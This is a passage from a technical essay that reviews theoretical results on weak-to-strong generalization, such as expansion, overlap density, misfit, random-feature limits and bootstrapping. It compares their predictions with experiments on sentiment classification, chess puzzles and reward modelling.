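Lang and colleagues tested the theory with the incredible/horrible rule on reviews from IMDb, a film website. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. They used paraphrases as neighbours. They had one language model paraphrase a review without using either word, then asked GPT-4 to rewrite a sentence of it with the word that makes the rule give the right label.

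The team trained the student five times on different subsets and, for each run, estimated the expansion of the examples the student got right. The table uses the lowest of the five estimates and the student's worst results.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weak labels (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated expansion (c) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the weak labels (d) | 12% | 29% |
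| Published bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicted that the student would beat the rule on negative reviews, and it gave no such guarantee for positive ones. (The published figures come from a tighter version of the theorem. The simpler formula above gives 9% and 37%.)

Both bounds leave out the robustness term, which the team didn't measure. For negative reviews the omission probably doesn't matter, because the student would have to be non-robust at about a quarter of them before the guarantee failed. The result for positive reviews is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Averaged over the five runs, the student was right on 69% of them and the rule on 67%, so the student did worse than the rule only in the worst runs.

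The rule labelled 6% of the reviews. On the other 94%, the student correctly classified 86% of the negative reviews and 75% of the positive ones, so coverage expansion was substantial. A student that only counted words did much worse, matching the rule's label on every review the rule covered and calling all the others negative. Both students had the same reviews and weak labels, so expansion depends on which distinctions the student can make as well as on the data.

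### Chess positions and preference pairs

Lang and colleagues estimated expansion only on film reviews. What follows about the other tasks is argument, not measurement.

Supervisors on yes/no tasks usually meet the requirement that α be below one half, but chess supervisors often get most puzzles wrong, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about their students. Some Qwen3 students still came close to their ceilings despite such labels, so failing this condition can't by itself explain why PGR fell with student size in the original chess experiments.

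Chess positions also lack obvious neighbours. In the puzzle described near the start, Black gives up the queen because a rook then mates on e1. If one white pawn stood a square further forward and gave the king a way out, the same move would lose the queen. The two boards would be almost identical but have different best moves. Paraphrasing a film review, by contrast, almost never changes its sentiment.

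Two games that reach the same position through different move orders are safer neighbours, because they have the same best move. Such pairs would help a student whose supervisor solves the puzzle in one order and fails in the other. This works only if the model reads the list of moves, as in the original experiments, because a list of the pieces on the board would be the same for both games.

A strong student might instead treat positions as similar when they share a tactic, such as mate on the back rank. But the winning moves in these positions are written differently, and the theorem only connects examples with the same correct answer. Turning each puzzle into a yes/no question about one candidate move would remove this obstacle, which is another reason to run the experiment suggested earlier.

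Preference pairs vary in whether paraphrasing can change the correct label. If one reply explains how to steal electricity and the other suggests legal help with the bill, paraphrasing both won't change which is more harmless. But if two replies list the same steps for removing a wine stain and the rater prefers the friendlier one, a paraphrase could easily remove the friendliness. The theorem also assumes that each input has one correct label, but two raters can disagree about the same pair. A team could define the majority's choice as correct, though for close pairs this would be nearly arbitrary.

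Robustness also matters more on preference tasks, because supervisors are less accurate. The weakest reward models in the original experiments were right about 60% of the time, or α = 0.4. At that error rate, each percentage point of non-robust examples adds 4 points to the bound, compared with 0.14 points at α = 0.06, which is typical of an easy sentiment task.

If this argument is right, students should gain more where the better reply is obvious. The results of Le and colleagues tend to support this, assuming that the better reply is clearer for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Averaged over three datasets of each kind, their naive Llama student gained 3.0 points on harmlessness and 2.2 on helpfulness, while their Qwen3 student gained 0.6 on harmlessness and lost 1.0 on helpfulness. With so few datasets, I'd treat this as a hint at most.

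### Can neighbours be chosen to fit the result?

The theorem works with any neighbourhood, which invites the objection that a researcher can always find one that gives the desired answer. Suppose we wait until the student is trained, then call two examples neighbours if they have the same correct answer and the student treats them alike. The student is now perfectly robust by definition. In the invented case, it got 230 of the 600 wrongly labelled questions right and 1,330 of the 1,400 correctly labelled ones. Expansion for that student is then

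c = (230/600) / (1,330/1,400) ≈ 0.40,

which is the value used above. The bound looks like a prediction, but we computed it from the result.

The obvious reply is to define the neighbourhood before training, using a rule that doesn't depend on the student's answers. Paraphrasing meets this requirement, and the film-review test could have counted against the theory. The test also gave an unfavourable bound for one of the two classes, which a neighbourhood chosen to support the theory would probably have avoided.

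This reply works for film reviews but not yet for comparisons between tasks. The team used a classifier trained on correct labels to reject paraphrases whose sentiment seemed to have changed, which is legitimate because the theorem only concerns neighbours with the same correct answer. But this procedure hides the share of neighbours a team has to reject, which is what should differ between reviews, chess positions and preferences.

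The choice of neighbourhood also affects which theorem applies. An earlier theorem about self-training requires expansion in the opposite direction, from wrongly to correctly labelled examples. For positive reviews, this expansion must be above 0.49, but the estimate was 0.32. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a different neighbourhood might have met the requirement.

A fair comparison would define neighbours by the same rule in all three families. For example, a team could use distance in the untrained student's activations, and report how often neighbours have the same correct answer before comparing the estimates of c with PGR.

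### Easy, hard and overlapping patterns

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) replaces general neighbourhoods with a more concrete requirement. It assumes that examples contain easy patterns, which both models can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can use. Some examples contain both, and their share of the data is called the overlap density.

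A review might say that a film is wonderful and also mention that the reviewer forgot to eat the popcorn. The supervisor labels the review correctly because of the word "wonderful", which is the easy pattern. From this label, the student can learn that forgotten popcorn, the hard pattern, is a good sign, and then use it to judge reviews with no obvious praise. Reviews with only the hard pattern can't teach the student this because their weak labels are too unreliable, and reviews with only the easy pattern don't mention the popcorn.

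Nobody marks these patterns in real data, so the team estimates them in two steps:

1. It sorts the examples by the supervisor's confidence and counts the least confident ones as hard-only.
2. It compares the activations for each remaining example with those for the hard-only examples. The most similar count as overlapping, and the rest as easy-only.

An algorithm places both cut-offs where the scores shift most abruptly. None of this requires correct answers.

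The language-model experiments used 19 of EleutherAI's datasets and the same pair of models. The team trained only a linear classifier on top of the student. For each dataset, it built training sets of equal size in which the share of overlapping examples ranged from none to all. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. On some datasets it approached the student's ceiling, while on others it stayed near or fell below the supervisor's accuracy.

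These experiments can't show that overlap itself caused the improvement. Adding overlapping examples also removed those on which the supervisor was least confident, so the labels probably became more accurate. In a simulation that separates the two effects better, adding overlapping examples helped the student with hard patterns, but adding easy-only examples with fairly reliable labels didn't.

One of the 19 datasets is HH-RLHF, so for overlap there is at least one estimate on preference data. The table shows it alongside four other datasets, with shares calculated from the published counts:

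| Dataset | Easy only | Hard only | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (sentiment) | 15% | 8% | 77% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 19% | 30% | 50% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 17% | 37% | 46% |
| HH-RLHF (preferences) | 6% | 55% | 40% |
| PAWS (recognizing paraphrases) | 36% | 51% | 13% |

HH-RLHF has the eighth-lowest overlap of the 19 datasets, not far below the median of 46%. The classification datasets differ from each other much more than HH-RLHF differs from the median. PAWS has the lowest overlap, which makes sense because its sentence pairs use nearly the same words with different meanings. Overlap density might therefore help explain why PGR varies among classification tasks, but this estimate gives little reason to expect a much lower PGR on preferences than on all of them. The dataset and models also differ from OpenAI's.

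Wen and colleagues report a related result on chat preferences. One of their Claude agents developed a method that it also named overlap density, though with a different score. The score favours examples whose weak label is predictable from the student's activations and matches the labels of nearby examples, and it includes two other criteria. Training on the top-scoring half gave a PGR of 75%. Repeated scoring may have inflated this figure somewhat, but it is still far above the best human-tuned result. This suggests that nearby examples in the student's activations carry useful information about preferences, which counts against the idea that preference data has no suitable neighbours.

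Shin and colleagues include no chess data, and their assumptions fit chess poorly. In their model, a supervisor is unsure about a hard-only example because it can't use any of the example's patterns. A weak chess player is often confidently wrong, because an easy pattern points to the wrong move. The right move in the puzzle above gives up the queen, so a supervisor that has learned to keep its queen would confidently reject it. The estimation method would then count the puzzle as easy-only or overlapping, and the student would learn from a wrong label as if it were reliable.

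### An easy feature from the supervisor, a hard one from pretraining

In overlap theory, the student learns the hard pattern during weak-to-strong training. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead models a student that already has the hard skill from pretraining. Its example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires both logical reasoning, a skill that is hard to learn but useful everywhere, and the language's own vocabulary, which is easier to learn.

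The correct label for an input vector x is

y = σₑ(βₑ · x) + σₕ(βₕ · x),

where βₑ and βₕ are perpendicular directions that represent the easy and hard features. A feature is easy if the label tends to rise or fall along its direction, since a single training step can detect such a trend. It is hard if there is no overall trend. For example, z² − 1 is high at both ends and low in the middle, so a straight line fitted to it is flat.

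After one training step on correct labels, the supervisor's weights align partly with the easy direction, but their alignment with the hard direction shrinks to zero as the numbers of dimensions and examples grow. Pretraining aligns the student with the hard direction, and after one step on the weak labels, the student is aligned with both.

The proof covers only a single training step and establishes only alignment. It doesn't show that the student's error is lower than the supervisor's, let alone by how much, so we can't use it to rank tasks by PGR.

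Classification fits this mechanism easily. The hard feature is understanding the text, and the easy one is knowing which question to answer about it. Preference modeling also seems to fit, if raters' general tastes are easy to learn and judging the content of a reply is hard. The mechanism would then predict good results for reward models, unless the models didn't learn the hard feature in pretraining.

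Noisy labels don't explain this either. In another part of the paper, both models are linear, use the same features and are trained with a penalty on large weights. The student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. The best penalty grows with the noise in the ground-truth labels, so a fixed penalty is more likely to be too small for a supervisor trained on noisy preferences. Noise therefore makes a gain easier to achieve in this simple setup.

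The mechanism is most useful for comparing the two sets of chess experiments. Writing a valid move would be the easy feature, and playing well the hard one. In the experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the student models still had to learn the easy feature, which even a supervisor whose answers are mostly wrong can teach. The student models used by Burns and colleagues already had it, so a very weak supervisor could teach them little more.

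## What theorems and stepwise training say about wider gaps

Expansion and overlap are properties of a task's examples. Other theorems relate the gain to properties of the weak and strong models, so they are more directly relevant to wider gaps. None of them is proved for a real language model. Most use a linear model trained on fixed features as a stand-in, on the grounds that finetuning changes a pretrained model so little that it behaves almost linearly.

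### Misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate a student's gain to its misfit, which is how far the trained student's predictions remain from the weak labels. They measure both error and misfit as an average squared difference, so a prediction that is off by 2 counts as 4. They make three assumptions:

- The student finds the predictor that fits the weak labels best, out of all those it could learn.
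- The set of predictors it could learn is convex, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set. This holds if finetuning trains only a final linear layer.
- One predictor in the set is exactly right.

Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The proof is geometric. Each predictor is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The supervisor W usually lies outside the student's set, while the truth T lies inside it. Training moves the student to S, the point in the set closest to W. Because the set is convex, it contains the straight line from S to T. If the angle at S between the directions to W and T were less than 90 degrees, a small step from S towards T would bring the student closer to W, but S is already the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem implies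 that the squared distance from W to T (the supervisor's error) is at least the squared distance from W to S (the misfit) plus the squared distance from S to T (the student's error).

In a small invented example, two inputs are equally common, and the student's features mean that the value it gives the second is always twice the value it gives the first.

| | Correct value | Weak label | Student's prediction |
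|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Second input | 4 | 4 | 4.8 |

The supervisor's error is (2² + 0²)/2 = 2. The misfit is (1.6² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.6. The student's error is (0.4² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.4, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. A model trained on correct labels would have no error, so PGR is 80%. The student improved on the supervisor overall, even though it introduced an error in the second answer, which the supervisor had right.

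For a linear student like this one, the angle at S is exactly 90 degrees and PGR equals the misfit divided by the supervisor's error, which is the share of that error the student can't represent. A weaker supervisor therefore raises PGR only if most of its additional errors are of a kind the student can't represent. A larger student raises PGR if its features suit the task better, but lowers it if they make the supervisor's errors easier to reproduce. If the student can match its supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no gain. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object to results of this type because a student that can't fit its supervisor may be a different model rather than a stronger one.

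In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The two matched less closely on real data. One experiment used eight small supervisors of different sizes to train the same pretrained model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error gave a predicted student error of 0.90 for the largest supervisor and 1.20 for the smallest, but the actual errors were 1.07 and 1.24. A second theorem allows for such differences by adding error terms for a student that can't represent the task perfectly and for a limited number of weak labels. The error from limited labels shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

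A large misfit can mean either a gain or a loss for the student, and the misfit alone doesn't show which. When the team swapped the two models, so that the better one was the supervisor, the misfit matched the student's loss instead of its gain. The same happened without a swap when the models had little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

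Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three original task families, which roughly means that misfit rose. By the simple rule, larger students should then have gained more on all three, but larger chess students with the weakest supervisors did not. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns squared error rather than the share of correct answers. Medvedev and colleagues point to later work that extends the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification.

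### How much a student can improve on its supervisor

Medvedev and colleagues study a student that could copy its supervisor perfectly and outperforms it only because training stops early. Both models are random-feature networks, which have a fixed, random first layer and a trained second layer. A model's strength is the number of units in its first layer. The supervisor learns from unlimited correct labels, so its only error comes from having too few units. The student has infinitely many units, starts with its trained weights at zero, and is trained only on the supervisor's labels.

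The student learns some patterns in the weak labels much faster than others. After training for time t, it has learned a share

1 − e^(−λₖt)

of the kth pattern, where λₖ is larger for simpler patterns. With λ = 1 for one pattern and 0.01 for another, a student that stops at t = 5 has learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second. If the true task consists of fast patterns, and most of the supervisor's errors lie in slow ones, stopping at the right moment keeps the task and leaves out most of the errors. With unlimited training, the student ends up identical to its supervisor.

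For a common type of unit and suitably simple tasks, PGR approaches 100% as the supervisor grows. The ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of supervisor units, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many supervisor units, the upper bound on this ratio is about a tenth as large. The student has infinitely many units throughout, so a huge difference in size does not by itself prevent a high PGR.

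The supervisor's error does set a limit, however. If L is that error, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4.

The limits for a good and a poor supervisor are:

| | Good supervisor | Poor supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest possible student error | 0.009 | 0.65 |
| Largest possible gain | 0.09 | 0.25 |
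| Largest possible PGR, if the ceiling model has no error | 91% | 28% |

The poor supervisor allows a larger gain but a much lower PGR. This fits the original classification and chess results, where PGR fell as supervisors got weaker. On reward modelling, PGR barely changed, and at about 10% it was usually too low for a limit like this to explain it.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out when a student can come close to the limit. They sort patterns by degree, a measure of complexity. With d input dimensions, a supervisor needs more than about dᵏ units to learn a pattern of degree k. Suppose d is 10 and the task is a single pattern of degree 2. Ignoring constants, a supervisor with 1,000 units has an error of about 0.1, and its best student has an error of about 0.01. A supervisor with only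 100 units learns little of the pattern, and so does its student, however large it is. (These results rest on an approximation that closely matches their simulations but that they haven't proved for this network.)

A student can therefore remove noise from its supervisor's labels, but can't recover a pattern that the supervisor failed to represent. This would explain why PGR on chess fell to almost zero with the smallest supervisors, if those models couldn't represent the tactics in most puzzles. It wouldn't explain why a larger student did worse than a smaller one with the same supervisor.

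The range of workable stopping times also depends on the supervisor. Training must last long enough for the student to learn the task but end before it starts to learn the supervisor's errors. In the example with d = 10, the longest workable training time is about 1,000 times the shortest for a supervisor with 100,000 units, but only about 10 times the shortest for one with 1,000 units. A fixed amount of training can therefore suit a good supervisor but be far too long for a weak one. This matches the early decline of reward models with much weaker supervisors, and it could also have affected the chess results, where training was long and had no early stopping.

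Tasks that mix simple and complex patterns make it harder to choose when to stop training the student. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the supervisor can learn both patterns, but by the time the student has learned the weaker, more complex one, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors on the simpler one. If the supervisor's error is 0.001, the best student's error is about 0.00001, compared with 0.000001 for a task with a single pattern.

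### Overlap, tuning and the number of labels

Four other theories attribute the gain to different causes. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in the correct labels that trained it. Each model uses a limited number of independent feature directions, called its intrinsic dimension. Let d_w be this number for the supervisor, d_s for the student and d_o for the overlap between them. The student inherits noise in the shared directions, but averages out the rest over N weak labels. If both models can represent the task almost perfectly,

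PGR ≥ 1 − d_o/d_w − (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_o)/d_w.

With 200 directions for the supervisor, 100 for the student and 1,000 weak labels, PGR is at least 86% if the overlap is 10, but only about 50% if it is 90. Earlier research found that stronger pretrained models tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions, so a larger student should usually recover more. A weaker supervisor's additional directions can make its noise easier to average out, but its failure to represent the task introduces errors that the student doesn't average out in this way. In a simulation where these errors were about as large as the noise, the student sometimes did worse than its supervisor.

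This theory fits the rise in PGR with student size on classification, but not the fall on chess. It also doesn't easily explain the low PGR on reward modelling. Raters' choices are noisy, which by this theory should favour a high PGR unless the two models' features overlap heavily. Nobody has reported the overlap for the original reward models.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, find a sharp threshold in the number of weak labels. Both models are linear classifiers for a two-way task, and the supervisor, trained on n correct labels, does barely better than chance. The student can represent everything the supervisor can, but the direction that determines the answer stands out more in its features. It then trains on nᵘ weak labels. As n grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if

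u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)),

and 50% if u is below this value. The student has nᵖ features, including nʳ prominent ones, and a larger q makes these less prominent. The supervisor's q_w and r_w have the same meaning. In one of their settings, p is 2, q and r are both 0.6, and q_w + r_w is 1.4, so the threshold is n¹. If the supervisor's features get slightly worse and the sum rises to 1.5, the threshold becomes n^1.1. For n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, that raises the number of weak labels needed from 10,000 to about 25,000. Better student features lower the threshold.

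A wider gap can therefore help or hurt, depending on which model changes. A supervisor that is barely better than chance can still produce an almost perfect student, but the student needs more labels if the supervisor is weaker. The theorem applies only up to a limited number of weak labels, and Wu and Sahai expect that with far more labels than features the student would start to imitate its supervisor. In their simulations, which used only 50 correct labels, accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping at the threshold.

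A difference in scoring can explain why this result seems to contradict the limit proved by Medvedev and colleagues, under which a supervisor that has learned almost nothing can't produce a good student. Their limit is on squared error, which can be high even when accuracy is perfect. Suppose the correct answers are +1 and −1, and a student predicts +0.01 and −0.01. Its squared error is 0.98, almost as bad as always predicting zero, but its accuracy is 100% because the sign is right every time. The limit therefore doesn't rule out the Qwen3 chess results either, in which students came close to their ceilings despite mostly wrong labels. Those students also had pretraining, whereas the student in the theorem learns everything from weak labels.

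Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, ask whether the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's as the number of correct labels, n, grows. Their models are random-feature networks trained with a penalty on large weights. The student can't improve the rate if the supervisor has the best possible size and penalty, but a well-tuned student always can if the supervisor fits too much of the noise in its labels. In an extreme case, the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all, while the student's falls as n^(−2/3) for one choice of task, so 1,000 times as many correct labels would make the student's error 100 times smaller.

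The improvement here depends on tuning rather than size. The student can improve the rate only if the supervisor is, in effect, the more flexible model, because the student has to smooth out the supervisor's noise. A larger student helps only until it has enough features to reach the best rate. A student can easily improve on a supervisor that is weak because it overfits, but has less opportunity to improve on one that is weak because it misses part of the task. Since the original experiments didn't vary supervisors in this way, their trends neither support nor contradict the theory.

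*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a student that trains to completion without a penalty, so a shortage of weak labels or student features has to filter out the supervisor's noise. In the first case, both models have the same features. The student can still outperform the supervisor because a limited number of labels captures only part of what the supervisor learned, and that part can include a larger share of the true pattern than of the noise. If there are at least as many labels as features, the student copies the supervisor exactly and gains nothing.

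The second case gives the student more features than the supervisor. The paper simulates inputs with 400 dimensions, 20 of which matter for the task, and a supervisor with 16 features. The first row below uses these values, and the others apply the same formula to a larger student and a weaker supervisor:

| | Supervisor's features | Student's features | Numbers of weak labels that give a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
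| Simulated setting | 16 | 320 | about 45 to 143 |
| Larger student | 16 | 800 | about 41 to 387 |
| Weaker supervisor | 8 | 320 | about 47 to 137 |

In this setting, a larger student tolerates many more weak labels, while a weaker supervisor narrows the range slightly. The formula applies when there are fewer labels than student features. When there are more labels than features, the student needs a suitable number of features, and more weak labels only help.

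There is some evidence of an upper limit in language models. The paper cites a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which training on more of the supervisor's labels eventually pushed the gain towards zero, even when a large capability gap remained. The simple model predicts that larger students should tolerate more labels, so this limit would not explain the decline in PGR in chess, where every student trained on the same 50,000 puzzles. Repeating the chess experiment with 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 weak labels would show whether the decline depends on their number.

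### Crossing the gap in smaller steps

If a wide gap is the problem, training through models of intermediate size should help. Burns and colleagues tested this with a method they call bootstrapping, in which each model, starting with the weakest, labels training data for the next larger one. They used two intermediate sizes, so the largest student was trained in the third round.

On chess, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it flattened under direct training. In preliminary trials, bootstrapping improved classification slightly and did not improve reward modelling.

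These results match how PGR changed with the gap in each family. The hypothetical cases below use one intermediate model. P₁ is the PGR of the first step, and P₂ is the PGR of the second.

| | Chess-like | Classification-like | Reward-modelling-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Ceiling of the middle model | 50% | 75% | 66% |
| Ceiling of the large model | 80% | 90% | 72% |
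| PGR of direct training | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| P₁ and P₂ | 40% and 40% | 30% and 45% | 10% and 10% |
| Middle student's accuracy | 38% | 64.5% | 60.6% |
| Large student, direct | 35% | 73.5% | 61.2% |
| Large student, two steps | 54.8% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
| Advantage of two steps | 19.8 points | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |

In the chess-like case, the middle student rises from 30% to 38%, and the large student then recovers 40% of the remaining 42-point gap. Training the large student directly recovers only 10% of the original 50-point gap. Two short steps work better because PGR is four times as high across a short gap as across a long one.

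The general formula is

overall PGR = 1 − (1 − P₂) × (1 − aP₁),

where a is the share of the original accuracy gap that lies below the middle model's ceiling. If PGR is the same for every gap, the two-step method still adds a × P × (1 − P). With P at 10% and a at one half, that is 4.5 percentage points of PGR, or about half a point of accuracy on a 12-point gap, which a preliminary trial could easily miss. Strictly, then, stepping can help a little without a fall in PGR, but a large benefit requires PGR to be much higher across short gaps.

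The formula is also optimistic because it treats the middle student as an ordinary supervisor trained on correct labels. The middle student learned from weak labels and may pass on the first model's systematic errors. In the classification-like case, the benefit disappears if P₂ falls from 45% to about 35%. This may be why bootstrapping helped so little on classification, even though better supervisors generally raised PGR there.

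Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried chains of students, which beat direct transfer as the students got larger. After direct training on chess, the larger OLMo2 students still had plenty of room to improve, but the largest Qwen3 student had almost reached its ceiling.

Theory suggests that chains have limits too. Medvedev and colleagues prove that if L is the first supervisor's error, no student in a chain of any length can have an error below

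(1 − √(1 − L))².

When L is 0.9, this is 0.47, compared with 0.65 for a single student. The highest possible PGR rises from 28% to 48%, although the proof doesn't show that any chain reaches 48%. Smaller steps therefore can't turn a nearly useless supervisor into a good one, at least when squared error is the measure and the students have no pretraining. In Wu and Sahai's setting, a chain of identical models brings no improvement, because a model can't improve by learning from its own labels, so each step needs a student with better features.

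### The predictions beside the original results

None of these theories predicts all three of the original trends. They explain the effect of weaker supervisors better than the effect of larger students. Several imply that PGR falls when a supervisor misses too much of the task, as it did on classification and chess. None explains why a larger student should recover less of the gap on chess but more on classification, unless the training recipe suits one task better than the other. Reward modelling is the hardest to explain, because PGR was low even across small gaps.

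| Result | Main assumption | Prediction for wider gaps | Classification | Chess | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Squared error, convex set of students | The gain is at least the misfit, which can rise or fall | Agrees: larger students had more misfit and larger gains | Conflicts with the simple rule: agreement fell but accuracy stayed flat under the weakest supervisors | Compatible, but doesn't explain the low PGR |
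| Medvedev and colleagues | Random features, early stopping, no pretraining | Student size is no obstacle, but a weaker supervisor lowers the highest possible PGR | Agrees on weaker supervisors | Agrees on weaker supervisors, doesn't explain the fall with student size | Doesn't explain a PGR that is low everywhere |
| Oliveira and Paquette | The same, with patterns sorted by complexity | Little gain once the task exceeds the supervisor's capacity, and less time to stop | Agrees on weaker supervisors | Agrees on the weakest supervisors, and long training may have made things worse | Agrees on early decline at wide gaps, but not on the low PGR at small ones |
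| *Discrepancies are Virtue* | Label noise causes most errors | A larger student usually recovers more, and a weaker supervisor has mixed effects | Agrees on larger students | Conflicts on larger students | Conflicts unless the models' features overlap heavily |
| Wu and Sahai | Linear classifiers, better features for the student | A better student needs fewer weak labels and a weaker supervisor requires more | Agrees in direction | Agrees on weaker supervisors, conflicts on larger students | Conflicts: PGR stayed near 10% instead of near 0% or 100% |
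| Wu and colleagues | Random features with a penalty on large weights | Tuning matters more than size | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Training to completion with limited labels or features | A larger student tolerates more weak labels | Not tested | Not tested, but larger students should have coped better with the same labels | Not tested |
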